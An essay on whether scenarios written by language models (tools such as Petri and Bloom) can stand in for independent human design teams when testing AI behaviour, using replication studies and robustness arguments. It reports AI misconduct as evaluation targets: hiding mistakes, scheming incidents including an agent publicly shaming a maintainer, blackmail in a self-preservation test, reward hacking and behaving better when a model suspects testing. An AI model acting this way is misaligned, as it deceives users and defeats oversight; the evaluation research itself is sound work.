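# Scenarios written by language models as a substitute for independent human design teams

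## What separate design teams do and what generated scenarios would replace

Researchers who study the behavior of AI models increasingly use other AI models to write the tests. Given a description of a behavior, such as flattering the user or hiding a mistake, a language model writes hundreds or thousands of scenarios in which the behavior might appear. In psychology and economics, separate teams have sometimes each designed their own test of the same idea, without consulting one another, to see whether the answer held up when the test changed. It is an open question whether many scenarios from one source can serve the same purpose.

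A design team here is a person or group that designs a test of a given hypothesis without seeing the other teams' designs. Agreement among several teams' results is strong evidence because a flaw in one team's test will probably not appear in all the others.

### Operationalization and replication

A hypothesis rarely specifies how to test it. To test the claim that rain makes drivers more careful, a researcher might compare average speeds on a stretch of motorway on wet and dry days, and count a lower speed on wet days as greater care. This is an operationalization, one concrete way of turning a hypothesis into a test. It consists of a situation (the motorway), a measure (speed) and a scoring rule (slower means more careful).

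A direct replication runs the same test again on new cases, here the same road and the same cameras the following winter. This guards against a fluke but not against a flaw in the test. Here the flaw is that rain also puts more cars on the road, and crowded traffic moves slowly whether or not drivers are taking care, so every repeat on that motorway would be biased in the same direction. A conceptual replication keeps the hypothesis and changes the test. For example, someone could count how often drivers signal before turning on quiet village streets. The village test will have other weaknesses, but congestion won't be one of them, and if both tests support the claim about rain, we can be much more confident in it.

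Conceptual replications are usually less informative than they sound. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* that researchers usually design them after reading the original result, and that failed ones often stay unpublished because anyone can blame the failure on the change of method. Their project avoided both problems.

### Fifteen teams and five hypotheses

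The project's coordinators collected five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit attitudes, each supported by one unpublished study. They recruited 15 teams of one to five researchers and gave them a neutral question in place of each hypothesis. For instance, the hypothesis that extreme first offers reduce trust became a question about whether people have more, less or the same trust in negotiators who make such offers. The teams did not see each other's materials or know the direction of the original results.

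Not every team tackled every question, so each hypothesis had 12 or 13 designs, including the original, for a total of 64. The coordinators then ran all the designs on two separate samples of about 7,500 people each, over 15,000 in total. Each participant received one randomly chosen design for each of the five hypotheses. Because assignment was random, differences between the participants could not explain differences in results between the designs.

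The table gives the average effect over all designs. The last row gives a correlation, and the other rows give Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals (0.2 conventionally counts as small).

| Hypothesis | First sample | Second sample | Supported across designs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People openly report their own automatic prejudices | 0.07 | −0.07 | No |
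| Extreme first offers reduce trust | 1.04 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Working without needing the money earns moral praise | 0.33 | 0.24 | Yes |
| A sports body's ban on performance enhancers matters more to people than a legal ban | 0.07 | 0.03 | No |
| People who judge by duties rather than outcomes are happier | r = 0.06 | r = 0.03 | No |

The teams' results differed widely, which the averages don't show. For four of the five hypotheses in the first sample and three of the five in the second, one team's materials produced a statistically significant effect in one direction while another team's produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. Even the narrowest range, for the performance-enhancer question in the second sample, ran from −0.37 to +0.26. Chance could account for only 1% to 24% of the variance among designs in the first sample, depending on the hypothesis. The differences mostly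 persisted with the second group of participants, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two samples' effects across the 64 designs.

Landy and colleagues tested whether some teams were better at this than others with an intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within a group are compared with results in general. The correlation was 0.40 when they grouped the effects by hypothesis, with a wide interval from 0.15 to 0.86, and −0.13 when they grouped them by team, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The hypothesis therefore mattered a fair amount, but knowing which team had written the materials did not help predict the effect.

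The coordinators also asked 141 scientists to read the materials and forecast the results. The average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the actual effect sizes, and the forecasters had some success even in telling apart different designs for the same hypothesis. But the average forecasts varied much less across designs than the results did, with a standard deviation of 0.10 against 0.56. Averaging over many forecasters reduces the variation somewhat. An expert who reads a test can partly predict which way its design will shift the result, but will probably underestimate the size of the shift.

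### Forty-five designs for one question

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) had a larger group of teams test one question, whether competition affects moral behavior. The coordinators randomly selected 50 of the 95 teams that submitted a design, and 45 of those delivered working software. About 400 online participants completed each design, 18,123 in all.

The designs had little in common on the surface. One team had people solve puzzles for five minutes and report their own scores for pay, then measured how much they overstated. In the competitive version, anyone who reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival earned a bonus. Another team had participants position sliders on a screen, then measured how much of 50 pence each person gave to charity. In the competitive version, the best of 25 won £10. A third team gave the competitive group symbolic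 medals by rank, then measured whether people paid a little to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

When the coordinators analyzed all the designs in the same way and pooled the results, they found a small harmful effect of competition (*d* = −0.086). Individually, seven designs showed a harmful effect at the usual 5% significance threshold and two showed a beneficial one.

Both projects used the same statistical model to pool their designs:

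*y*ᵢ = *μ* + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is the effect that design *i* yields, *μ* is the average true effect over designs, *u*ᵢ is the difference between design *i*'s true effect and *μ*, and *e*ᵢ is the sampling error from testing a limited number of people. Adding participants reduces *e*ᵢ but does not change *u*ᵢ. Huber and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of *u* at 0.169, about 1.6 times the average sampling error. A researcher who picked one of these designs at random should therefore expect a result anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308. With unlimited participants the range would still be −0.415 to 0.246, so even the direction of the effect would be uncertain. Pooling the 45 designs put *μ* between −0.144 and −0.027.

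The evidence is mixed on whether the spread comes from bad designs. Landy and colleagues dropped the 18 sets of materials that outside raters found least informative and reached much the same conclusions. In the competition project, the teams' ratings of one another's designs explained almost none of the variation. But in the better-rated half of that project's 45 designs, the statistical evidence for real differences was weaker, and the harmful effect was no longer significant at the 5% level.

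*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of spread with others. The true effects typically had a standard deviation of 0.06 when laboratories ran one design on different populations, and 0.23 when teams used different designs with participants from the same population. Choices in analyzing the data also mattered a great deal. The figure for designs is uncertain because it summarizes only eleven estimates, ten from the five-hypothesis project and one from the competition project. Holzmeister and colleagues knew of no other studies that isolated the effect of design. The populations were also mostly students in Western countries, who may resemble one another more than people in general do.

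### What the teams supplied and where they overlapped

The prejudice hypothesis shows most clearly why the extra teams were useful. The original questionnaire asked people whether they sometimes had prejudiced feelings that they could not prevent, and most agreed. Most people in both new samples also agreed, so the direct replication succeeded. Twelve other designs tested the same hypothesis in different ways, and the average effect across all thirteen was 0.00. Landy and colleagues later suspected the original wording, because qualifiers such as "sometimes" make a statement easy to accept and each item combined two claims. Repeating the same questionnaire would never have exposed this problem. Across the whole project, all five original effects replicated with the original materials, but three were not supported when other people designed the tests.

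The teams chose different situations and measures because they read the hypothesis differently. They could disagree, for example, about whether morality means not cheating or giving, or whether competition needs a prize or just a ranking. Each reading brings its own mistakes, and averaging partly cancels them because they don't all bias the results in the same direction.

The designs within each project were only partly independent. Every team started from the same sentence, which came from one field with one literature. Landy and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, and four of their 15 teams included people who had developed one of the original studies. All designs had to run as online questionnaires of five minutes or less. Huber and colleagues required monetary incentives and forbade deceiving participants. Within those rules, 23 of their 45 teams independently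 chose cheating or deception as their measure of moral behavior. If small-stakes cheating among strangers online is a poor measure of moral behavior, about half of the designs share that error, and averaging will not remove it. Both groups of researchers thought their restrictions had probably made the designs more alike.

### Replacing the teams with a generator

Projects like these take a lot of effort, and Landy and colleagues conceded that the same effort could have produced initial evidence on far more ideas. A language model can write thousands of scenarios in hours. If what matters is that a result holds across many different tests, recruiting separate teams may be unnecessary.

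Such a test involves three models. Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI assistant hides its own mistakes. A person writes a short instruction, the seed. A *generator model* uses the seed to write scenarios, called variants. In one, the assistant has miscounted a bakery's flour order. In another, it has entered the wrong date for a patient's appointment. The *target model*, the one under test, responds to each scenario. A *judge model* then reads the transcript and scores it for concealment, say from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of scenarios that score above a chosen threshold. A generator that conducts the whole conversation, playing the user and supplying the results of any tools the target calls, is called an auditing agent.

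The two crowdsourced projects lend the proposal some support. They showed that results differ enormously between designs, but not that it takes different people to produce such varied designs. Each team contributed a single design per hypothesis, with one exception where a team shortened its own long questionnaire, so nobody knows how widely one team's results would have varied if it had written thirteen designs. Team identity predicted nothing, which is at least compatible with one inventive author producing designs as varied as those of many teams.

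A thousand variants may amount to one operationalization. For example, every scenario about hidden mistakes might have the user ask a direct question just after the error, and the judge might always count an incomplete answer as concealment. Even if the setting changed from a bakery to a clinic, the measure and the scoring rule would stay the same. A target model that is merely terse would then look dishonest in every variant. In the equation above, the large number of scenarios would shrink *e* to almost nothing but leave *u* unchanged, so the researchers would have a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A separate team might have tested whether the assistant volunteers the error before anyone asks, or whether it alters a log file, and a terse model could pass both tests.

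Before language models could write tests, psychologists could already vary an experiment without recruiting more teams by randomizing its surface features, such as the symbols, colors and presentation speeds in a laboratory task. Landy and colleagues chose separate designers instead, arguing that distinct studies test a hypothesis more broadly than variations on one basic design. Generated scenarios could resemble distinct studies or variations on one design, depending on what the generator varies.

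*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gave 12 leading models from four companies the full text of a paper and asked for new hypotheses that would extend it. It compared the answers' embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, within each model and between models. Asking several models added only limited diversity over asking one model repeatedly, which gives some reason to expect generated scenarios to be similar too. However, proposing a hypothesis is a different task from designing a test of one, and two test descriptions can be close in meaning while differing in the one detail, such as a scoring rule, that decides the result.

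## Deciding which conclusions need independent designs

Similarity among generated scenarios matters more for some conclusions than for others. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 scenarios in which an assistant has made a mistake, and the judge finds concealment in 225 of the transcripts. Researchers might conclude that concealment can occur, that it occurs at a certain rate, that this model conceals more than another, or that the model has a general disposition to hide its mistakes. One scenario can be enough to show that concealment can occur, but showing a general disposition depends heavily on independent designs.

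### Four conclusions from one suite

One authentic transcript is enough to show that a behavior can occur, provided that it really contains the behavior and nobody told the model to misbehave. Who or what wrote the scenario doesn't matter. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) analyzed more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X. They found 698 incidents of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that users or developers do not want, or of related behavior. They treat such incidents as proof that at least some models do these things in some circumstances. In the incident that scored highest on their scale, a programming agent published a blog post shaming a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent's owner then released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything of the kind, and this evidence supported the conclusion more than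 a second design team could have.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticized research on AI scheming for relying too much on anecdotes, as research on ape language did in the 1970s. An anecdote is good evidence that something can happen but poor evidence of how often or how generally it does.

A rate is meaningful only for a defined set of situations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, but they could not tell how much of the increase came from changes in the models' behavior, wider use of AI agents or people paying more attention. A generated suite has a known number of scenarios, but its elicitation rate still depends on which situations the generator happened to write. The table shows two hypothetical models that conceal mistakes at different rates depending on whether the user asks about the mistakes.

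| | User asks directly | User does not ask | Suite with half of each | Suite where one user in ten asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| Model B | 20% | 15% | 17.5% | 15.5% |

Neither overall figure for model A is wrong, but a figure measures how often the model conceals mistakes in real use only if the suite has the same mix of situations as real use. Sampling scenarios from records of real conversations would do more to match that mix than recruiting design teams.

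Comparisons between models are safer when errors affect both models equally. If both face the same scenarios and the judge's errors add five percentage points to each score, the difference between the scores is still correct. But errors often affect models unequally. A judge that misclassifies brevity as concealment will penalize the terser model, and in the table, which model looks worse depends on the suite.

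A disposition is a claim about situations that nobody has tested. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the contrast between capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that the usual summary scores for propensities depend on the mix of situations in the test. They instead estimate a model's position *θ* on a scale, for example from reckless to overcautious. A task goes well if *θ* lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and the probability of success is

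*P* = *A* · *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) · *σ*(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

where *σ* is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharply success falls off near the limits, and *A* scales the peak to 1. Given many tasks with known limits, the researchers find the *θ* that best fits a model's successes and failures. They deliberately pushed six families of models toward one end of a scale or the other, and found that a *θ* estimated from one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks they had held back.

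Predicting new cases is the right kind of test for a disposition. But the language model GPT-4.1 set the task limits by following the researchers' scoring guides, so a mistake in those guides could have affected the whole exercise. The questionnaire on automatic prejudice had a similar weakness, which replications with the same wording did not expose. To claim a disposition, researchers need tests that would not all be wrong for the same reason.

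### Independent errors

Wimsatt (1981) called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it (*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*). If *m* methods each fail with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, the probability that they all fail is *p*ᵐ. Three such methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail one time in a thousand.

Researchers can easily assume independence where there is none. Wimsatt's main example is twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favor a trait because it benefits a whole group. Nearly all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. The modelers included both sympathizers and skeptics, and most of their simplifying assumptions differed. But five false assumptions were common among the models, each of which made group selection look weaker than it was, and every model contained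 at least three of them. The models were therefore not independent, even though many different people had written them. Wimsatt called this pseudorobustness.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give a more precise condition. Methods can use different materials or theories and still fail to be independent in the sense that matters. For two positive results *E*₁ and *E*₂ and a hypothesis *H*, they require that

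*P*(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) = *P*(*E*₁ | *H*) × *P*(*E*₂ | *H*)

and that the same equation hold when *H* is false. The vertical bar means "given". When *H* is false, a positive result is an error, so the condition then means that an error in one design does not make an error in the other any more likely. The results themselves can be correlated, and they should be, because good tests all respond to the same truth. Separate authors and different wording may make independent errors more likely, but they don't guarantee them. By the same definition, one author could produce two designs with independent errors.

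A shared step can undermine evidence that looks varied. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, which they had seen with both electron and light microscopes after preserving the cells in several ways. All this evidence relied on one technique for preparing samples, and most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were an artifact. But a conclusion that rests on a shared step may still be true. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA could turn one type of bacteria into another. All six relied on the same purification method, and critics objected that the samples might still contain protein. The researchers were right about DNA, but agreement among the six analyses could not rule out protein contamination.

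Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption does no harm if it is well established. For example, design teams can all trust the software that records their transcripts. Sharing an untested idea of what concealment looks like is more serious.

### How much unanimous results can show

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. When separate tests have independent errors, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied together.

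Suppose there is a probability *q* = 0.1 that a suite has a flaw that makes every variant positive regardless of the truth, such as a judge that counts every short answer as concealment. The probability that all the variants come out positive is then at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, and at least 0.1 if it is false, because the flaw alone would produce that result. If they do all come out positive, the likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/*q* = 10, however many variants the suite contains. Someone who began with even odds should end up no more than about 91% confident in the hypothesis.

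Suppose three teams each run their own suite, and each has an independent 10% chance of such a flaw. If the hypothesis is false, all three will report unanimous positives only if every suite is flawed, which has a probability of 0.001. The likelihood ratio is 1,000. But the teams may also share a flaw, perhaps because they all started from the same misleading description of the behavior. If the probability of a shared flaw is 0.02, the probability of a false unanimous result is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, and the ratio falls to about 48.

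| Number of teams | Separate flaws only | With an additional 2% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 48 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 50 |

If a shared flaw is possible, a second team makes the evidence four times as strong, and all further teams together, however many there are, would strengthen it by less than another 50%. The probabilities are invented, but generators do have biases that affect all their scenarios. The calculation also assumes that flaws are equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, that each suite is large enough to rule out chance errors, and that a real disposition shows up in every variant.

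That last assumption is generous. If a model with the disposition shows it in 90% of sound variants and a model without it tests positive in 10%, the ratio for a single suite peaks at 7.6 after two unanimous variants. It then falls to 4.1 after ten and to nearly 1 after fifty. A real disposition would have produced some exceptions across fifty variants, so perfect agreement suggests a flaw in the suite.

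*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this effect in police line-ups. It assumes even prior odds of guilt and uses experimental evidence that witnesses identify a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are biased so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. But if a biased procedure's results still depend partly on the truth, enough data will eventually restore confidence. The limit of 10 therefore applies to flaws that make a suite completely uninformative, and a suite with a milder bias could do better.

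### When one source can be better than several

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found an exception to the rule that varied evidence is stronger. In their model, an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability *r*. Otherwise it ignores the truth and gives a positive report with probability *a*. Given one positive report, they asked whether a second would add more if it came from the same instrument or from an independent one. The independent instrument is better when

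(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < ½

When the product is larger than a half, using the same instrument twice is better. If an unreliable instrument would seldom give positive reports, two positive reports in a row are a good sign that the instrument is reliable.

This exception gives little support for using generated suites, because the concern is a bias that makes positive results likely even when they are wrong. Whenever *a* is at least a half, the independent instrument is better. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, likewise found that varied evidence regains its advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased rather than random, although partial independence between sources complicates the result.

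Bovens and Hartmann also considered tests of two different consequences of a hypothesis. A second positive result always increases confidence in the hypothesis if the tests use independent instruments, but it can reduce confidence if they share one. This can happen when the instrument is probably unreliable and tends to give positive results, and the consequences are not very likely even if the hypothesis is true. For example, a suite from one generator might show an assistant both denying its errors and altering log files, and the second finding could reasonably make a reader trust the suite less.

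### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong way to understand why varied evidence persuades scientists. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. Pollen from other plants moved in the same way, so the motion was not peculiar to one plant. Powdered minerals moved too, so the cause could not be a vital force in living matter. These experiments shared most of their conditions, and a fault in one would probably have affected the others. Each was still valuable because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. On Schupbach's account, a new test adds the right kind of diversity if the favored hypothesis would explain getting the same result again, while some rival not yet ruled out would explain not getting it.

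For each new variant in a generated suite, researchers can ask whether it could rule out the framing as the cause of the behavior. If the user in every scenario asks accusingly whether the assistant has made a mistake, moving the scene from a bakery to a clinic rules out an explanation specific to bakeries, but the accusing question could still be the cause. A few variants without that question would tell researchers more about its effect than a thousand new settings.

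Suppose the probability of a flaw is 0.1, with 0.06 coming from the accusing question and 0.04 from everything else. If the assistant still conceals its mistakes when nobody asks, the question cannot fully explain the concealment. The probability of a false unanimous result then falls from 0.1 to 0.04, and the upper limit on the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 25.

This is a good argument for letting a generator do part of the teams' work, because a generator can write the variant without the question as easily as a team could. But someone has to suspect the question before requesting that variant. A separate team might leave the question out without having thought about it, and so rule out a rival explanation that nobody had listed. Stegenga and Menon agree with Schupbach that independence proves less than many philosophers have supposed, but they defend it as a sound account of one kind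 of varied evidence. They also concede that researchers can seldom be sure their evidence is independent. Schupbach's test is easier to apply, but it only protects against rivals that someone has thought of.

### When a suite finds no misbehavior

Suppose instead that all 1,000 variants come out negative. If they are a random sample of some type of situation and the judge is accurate, the model probably misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such situations, since a higher rate would produce all negatives less than 5% of the time. The evidence that the model lacks the disposition altogether is limited in the same way as before, because a flaw could make every variant negative regardless of the truth. For example, the generator may never have written a situation in which the model would misbehave, or the judge may miss subtle concealment. If there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, the likelihood ratio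 in favor of a well-behaved model cannot exceed 10.

The target model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Using separate teams would not fix this, because they would all be running tests. If there were a 0.3 probability that recognition hid the behavior from every team, the likelihood ratio could not exceed about 3.3, however many teams took part.

Transcripts from real use partly avoid the problem, which is one reason Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected them. They still found cases in which a model wrongly assumed that a real user was testing it. People also post only what they notice, so a lack of public incidents is weak evidence of good behavior. But a single valid transcript of a bad behavior would refute the claim that it cannot occur, however many test suites had failed to find it.

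### Correcting a shared bias

One objection to all this is that a shared error can be easier to deal with than many separate ones, because a single correction may remove it everywhere. Wimsatt himself observed that the errors of a rule of thumb are systematic, so people who understand the rule can allow for them. Suppose a judge flags 90% of transcripts that contain concealment and 20% of those that don't. If it flags 34% of a suite, the true rate is

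(0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20

The researchers have corrected a thousand variants at once, and they did not need another design team.

They did need the 90% and 20% figures, which they could not have obtained from the judge's own scores, because a perfect judge would also flag 34% of the transcripts if the true rate were 34%. Someone has to score a sample by a more trustworthy method. Bovens and Hartmann treat this calibration of a doubtful instrument against better ones as a separate strategy.

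Someone first has to suspect a bias. The biologist M. J. Wade closely examined the assumptions of the twelve group selection models only after experiments with flour beetles had contradicted their predictions. New ways of preserving bacteria helped to show that mesosomes were artifacts.

A suite's own results can sometimes suggest a flaw, for example when they are more uniform than a real disposition would produce, but they do not show what the flaw is or how large it is. Outside evidence could come from transcripts scored by people, records of real use, or another team's design. New variants from the same generator can also reveal a bias if they change the feature that causes it.

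## Building a generated suite and seeing what stays fixed

Whether new variants expose a bias depends on how the generator produces them. Current tools build scenarios in stages, and each stage influences everything produced after it.

### From written questions to simulated conversations

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used language models to generate 154 evaluation datasets. For the simplest, they told a model to write yes/no questions. The most elaborate, which took several stages of generation and filtering, were Winogender schemas, sentences that test whether a model associates occupations with a gender. Crowdworkers rated the examples as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels. The researchers also used the datasets to discover new model behaviors, such as larger models more often repeating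 a user's opinion back to them.

The ratings are good evidence that the individual questions made sense. But a rater who checks questions one at a time is unlikely to notice what they all leave out. Every item in a yes/no dataset also measures the same thing, a model's answer about a situation, which may differ from what the model would do in it.

Newer tools have the target model act in a simulated situation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released one called Petri in October 2025 and tried it on 14 models with 111 seeds, which are instructions for an auditing agent. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the tool with a seed that tells the agent to play a user entering a manic episode without realizing it and see whether the target will support destructive plans.

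The agent first plans the scenario, then writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and declares any tools the target may use. Next it writes the user's first message, perhaps from someone who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. The target replies, the agent answers with the next message, and they continue until the agent stops or reaches a limit. If the target uses a tool, the agent makes up the result. Afterwards a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of qualities and gives its reasons. It also rates the audit itself, for example on whether the scenario was plausible.

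The agent can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the agent can return to the start, leave out the savings account and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The agent remembers the first attempt, but the target doesn't. This is a good way to discover whether a behavior can occur, but it makes it harder to estimate how often it does. If a target gave in to each framing 20% of the time, independently, an agent with four attempts would succeed at least once in 59% of audits.

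Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. In May 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version includes more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside real coding software, which supplies the system prompt and tools that the auditing agent would otherwise invent.

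### The people who write the seeds

Much of the variety in Petri's standard suite comes from people. Anthropic recommends spending most of the effort on a long list of possible behaviors and situations, drawn from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. The researchers then draft rough seeds and discard those that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to be informative. They try the rest on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, then read the transcripts and revise any seed that the auditing agent did not carry out as intended.

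The 181 seeds took real design work, but they aren't independent designs of one test, because they cover many different behaviors and the researchers who maintain the library revised them by common standards. Trying out seeds on older models is a sensible way to find ineffective ones, though it may favor temptations that worked on those models over ones that would work on newer models. Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit a behavior, a number it calls "largely arbitrary", and recommends comparing models instead.

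The researchers also found that the auditing agent often filled gaps in vague seeds with unrealistic details. They added concrete background to the seeds, specified varied names and places, and removed wording that implied a lack of oversight. They also moved some opportunities for misbehavior later in the conversation and made them less obvious. A more detailed seed gives its author more control but leaves less for the generator to vary. If the author misunderstands the behavior, a detailed seed will reproduce that mistake in every conversation more faithfully than a vague one would.

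### Bloom's four stages

In Petri, people write the seed for each scenario. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates that step too. Its seed is a configuration file with a description of one behavior, optional example transcripts, and settings such as the choice of models and conversation length.

In the first stage, *understanding*, a model reads the description and examples and writes a longer account of what the behavior is, how it comes about and why it matters. Bloom gives this account to the models in later stages to keep them focused on the behavior. In the second stage, *ideation*, a model writes the scenarios. Each one specifies a situation, a simulated user, the target's system prompt, the environment and an example of how the behavior might appear.

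The third stage, *rollout*, resembles a Petri audit. An agent writes the opening messages and then plays the user and any tools until it elicits the behavior or reaches the maximum number of turns. It does not normally roll the conversation back. In the fourth stage, *judgment*, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarizes the whole suite. Gupta and colleagues usually report the elicitation rate as the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

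Their test of self-preservation shows how much the seed fixes in advance. The description defined self-preservation as acting to maintain one's functionality, existence or goals, often by resisting shutdown or modification. The seed's one example was a transcript from an earlier experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail. Every conversation ran for up to five turns in a simulated environment without a user. Bloom wrote 100 scenarios per suite within those limits. Another researcher might instead have tested whether a model quietly copies its files during a long programming job, or how it advises a user who is considering replacing it.

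The researchers generated three suites for each model and found that elicitation rates mostly varied little between them. This suggests that sampling error, the *e* in the earlier equation, is small. But all three suites started from the same seed, so comparing them provides little information about *u*, the effect of the design.

The current version relies on the description even more. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains that the description drives scenario generation, the auditing agent's instructions and the judge's scoring. The generator also writes the judge's rubric, which defines what each score range means for that behavior. One paragraph can thus determine all three parts of an operationalization. If a description defines concealment as an incomplete answer to a question about an error, the generator would probably write users who ask about errors and a rubric that penalizes terse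 replies.

People can intervene between stages because Bloom saves its account of the behavior, its scenarios and its rubric as readable files. The documentation suggests reviewing and editing each of them. For example, someone who notices that the user asks a direct question in every scenario can add scenarios where the user doesn't.

### Ten scenarios in five versions

The original Bloom has a diversity setting, *d*, that controls the share of distinct scenarios in a suite. For a suite of *n* conversations, the generator writes *dn* distinct scenarios and produces 1/*d* versions of each. At a diversity of 0.2, a suite of 50 conversations contains 10 distinct scenarios, each in five versions (the original and four altered copies).

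In a suite about hidden mistakes, one of the ten scenarios might involve the bakery that received the wrong amount of flour. Its five versions might change the baker's name, the size of the order or the tone of the request. It would be accurate to report 50 conversations, but they would cover only ten situations.

The current version sets the number of base scenarios and the number of variations per scenario separately. For example, five base scenarios with two variations each make 15 evaluations. Each variation is a minimal change of a specified kind. The "noise" kind alters an inconsequential detail, such as the name of the user or a tool, and another kind adds emotional pressure. Researchers can also define their own kinds, so they could ask for a version of every scenario in which the user never mentions the error.

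Small variations are useful because a minor change can tip a borderline scenario either way, and testing several versions gives a better estimate of how often that situation elicits the behavior. Gupta and colleagues found that scores varied most between versions for scenarios with middling averages, and the same was true when they repeated scenarios unchanged. Part of this pattern arises because averages near either end of a 1–10 scale leave less room for variation.

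Raising the diversity setting to 1 would replace the ten situations with fifty. The researchers tried six settings on a suite about encouraging delusions, and the model that summarizes suites gave higher diversity ratings at higher settings, so the setting works as intended. But the behavior can still be measured in only one way across all fifty situations, and a single diversity rating doesn't separate variety in situations from variety in measurement.

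### What every variant inherits

The table shows what usually varies within a Bloom suite and what stays fixed. The seeds differ in Petri's standard suite, but scenarios from one seed share most of the same fixed features.

| Part of the test | What differs between variants | What all variants have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The form it might take | The person's description and the generator's longer account of it |
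| Examples | How closely a scenario follows them | The transcripts and the kind of test they demonstrate |
| Situation | Setting, task, names and tools | The generator's idea of where the behavior would occur |
| Users and tools | Characters, messages and results | The model that plays them and its general instructions |
| Scoring | The transcript and its score | The rubric, the judge model and the threshold |

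Examples can strongly influence a generated suite. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to repeat a test of whether Claude models favor themselves when they should be neutral. Anthropic's original test showed a model several items, attributed one of them to that model and asked it to pick the best. The researchers gave Bloom four transcripts in the same format and obtained a similar ranking of four models. Because the examples supplied the design, this was closer to a direct replication than a new test of the hypothesis.

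When the researchers removed the examples, the generator tended to choose a different but also valid format, and the models showed less bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the least biased in almost every configuration. That finding is therefore more robust than the ranking of the other three models, which changed considerably with how much reasoning the researchers allowed the generator.

Background material has a similar effect. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditing agents extra material and measured how the targets' scores changed. They ran about 20 conversations in each condition for each of four pairs of auditing agent and target. One behavior they scored was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks.

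Some agents received transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, along with the abstract of that benchmark's paper. Reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on the 10-point scale. The abstract alone produced most of the increase. Other agents received a real codebase as inspiration. In the two pairings whose scores were high enough to fall, the averages dropped from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8.

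The conversations within each condition all differed, but a shared paragraph or codebase shifted the average by several points. Neither resource consistently affected sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions. With another team's seeds for reward hacking, the transcripts and abstract no longer raised the scores, although codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairings. Separate design teams can show when a conclusion depends on one team's wording, as the conclusion about the transcripts did.

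The generator model is a further common factor, and Gupta and colleagues found that replacing it can shift the results substantially.

### What generation makes easier

The strongest practical argument for generated suites is how much work human-designed ones take. The 45 designs in the competition project required 45 teams with working software. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to devise, refine and generate four evaluations, which they ran on 16 models. Petri's makers estimate that a researcher can test a new hypothesis with minutes of hands-on work, although a full run of the standard seeds takes a few hours and incurs noticeable model fees.

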